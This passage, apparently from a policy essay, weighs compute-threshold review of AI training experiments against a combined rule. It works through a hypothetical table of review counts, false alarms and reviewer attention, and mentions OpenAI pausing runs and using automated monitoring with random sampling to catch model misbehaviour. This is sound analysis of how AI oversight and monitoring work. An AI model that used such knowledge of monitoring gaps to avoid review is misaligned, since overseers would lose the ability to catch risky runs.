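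However, she also knows which model she is starting from, what the training tasks are and what network access she has asked for. Of the triggers that apply to individual experiments, only measured ability can't be known before the run. Compute's remaining advantage is objectivity, since two reviewers will usually agree more closely on a FLOP count than on whether a set of debugging exercises teaches hacking. Network access is nearly as easy to check because the company controls the connection, while the skill being trained is the hardest to determine.

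Reviewers can also use compute to identify which base models deserve close study. Low-compute methods depend on the base model and usually achieve more when it was trained with more compute, as Ruiloba Portilla's data showed for inference. Epoch AI expects frontier abilities to keep appearing where developers use the most compute, and argues that a threshold only needs to identify models that deserve scrutiny, without predicting exactly what they can do. *Beyond Training* is more critical of thresholds but still treats them as a useful first screen. A company that examines each high-compute base model thoroughly may be able to let most small experiments on it go ahead.

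This is a good argument for counting the compute behind base models. It doesn't support exempting every small experiment from review, because a base model's examiners can easily miss an ability that appears once in 20,000 attempts, and can't anticipate what a stronger teacher model will add. The examination also goes out of date, since a company that cleared a model in 2024 could not have tested it with the reinforcement learning recipes and scaffolds of 2026.

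OpenAI's decisions in August support both sides. On 18 August, it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to check the model's behaviour and its safeguards. Using size this way was sensible, because the small runs provided evidence before the company committed to the large one. Ten days later it restarted the large run under new security requirements, but on 1 September it was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but small size clearly wasn't enough for a run to go ahead.

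The most practical defence of compute-based review is that reviewers have limited time. Low-compute experiments are quick partly because a researcher can start one without asking anybody, and she may try dozens of variations in a week. If each needs approval, research slows down and the reviewers stop reading carefully. Anthropic's dismissed warnings show that such inattention does happen. Automated monitoring helps because it can cover every run, but people still have to deal with the alerts and judge abilities that don't show up as misbehaviour.

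### How many reviews a combined rule would need

In a hypothetical example, a large developer runs 1,000 experiments a month, 20 of which use more than 10²³ FLOP. Five of the 1,000 are risky, meaning that a careful reviewer who understood them would stop or change them. Only one of those five uses more than 10²³ FLOP.

Under a compute-only rule, reviewers read the plans for the 20 large experiments. One is risky and the other 19 are false alarms. The four small risky experiments go ahead without review.

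The combined rule keeps those 20 reviews. It also sends a smaller experiment to review if it uses one of the developer's strongest models as base or teacher and either trains a dangerous skill or gives the model new network access. Suppose this picks out three of the four small risky experiments and 5% of the 976 small harmless ones, which is about 49:

**reviews = 20 large + 3 small risky + 49 small harmless = 72**

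The reviewers now see four of the five risky experiments, with 68 false alarms. By comparison, a cumulative count would require 800 reviews if 800 of the experiments start from a large base model.

The table changes one assumption at a time. In the last row, the combined rule picks out the one remaining small risky experiment three times in four, so that row's result is an average over both outcomes.

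| Assumption | Compute-only: reviews | Risky runs caught | False alarms | Combined: reviews | Risky runs caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 20 | 1 of 5 | 19 | 72 | 4 of 5 | 68 |
| Rule flags 20% of small harmless runs | 20 | 1 of 5 | 19 | 218 | 4 of 5 | 214 |
| Rule flags only 1 of the 4 small risky runs | 20 | 1 of 5 | 19 | 70 | 2 of 5 | 68 |
| 4 of the 5 risky runs are large | 20 | 4 of 5 | 16 | about 70 | 4.75 of 5 | 65 |

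The last row assumes that most risky experiments are large, as defenders of compute-based review believe. In that case, the combined rule requires 50 extra reviews a month to catch less than one more risky experiment. Under the starting assumptions, about the same number of extra reviews catches three more. The case for a combined rule therefore depends heavily on how often small experiments are dangerous, which the benchmark results in this field don't measure.

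The table also assumes that reviewers recognise every risky experiment they see. If they instead recognised 90% when reading 72 plans but only 40% when reading 218, they would catch 3.6 risky experiments a month in the first case and 1.6 in the second, even though the rule flags the same four in both. If they recognised only 10% when reading all 1,000 plans, they would catch 0.5 a month, fewer than the 0.9 they would catch under the compute-only rule at 90% recognition. Reviewing every plan can therefore catch fewer risky experiments than reviewing only the large runs.

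At four hours per review, the combined rule requires 288 hours of work a month under the starting assumptions, or about two full-time reviewers. The compute-only rule requires 80 hours, and reviewing everything requires 4,000. Two reviewers would be a small expense for a company that trains frontier models, but many university groups could not afford them.

A developer could measure its own rates by reviewing a random sample of the experiments that its rule doesn't flag. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring passes a random 5% of the activity its first filter didn't flag to the next stage, because the company is still checking whether the filter catches unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. Under the compute-only rule, a 5% sample of the 980 small experiments would mean 49 extra reviews a month, as many as the harmless experiments that the combined rule flags. If four of the 980 were risky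 each month, reviewers who recognise risky experiments would have a 91% chance of finding at least one within a year. Finding none in that time would be fairly good evidence that risky small experiments are rarer than this example assumes.
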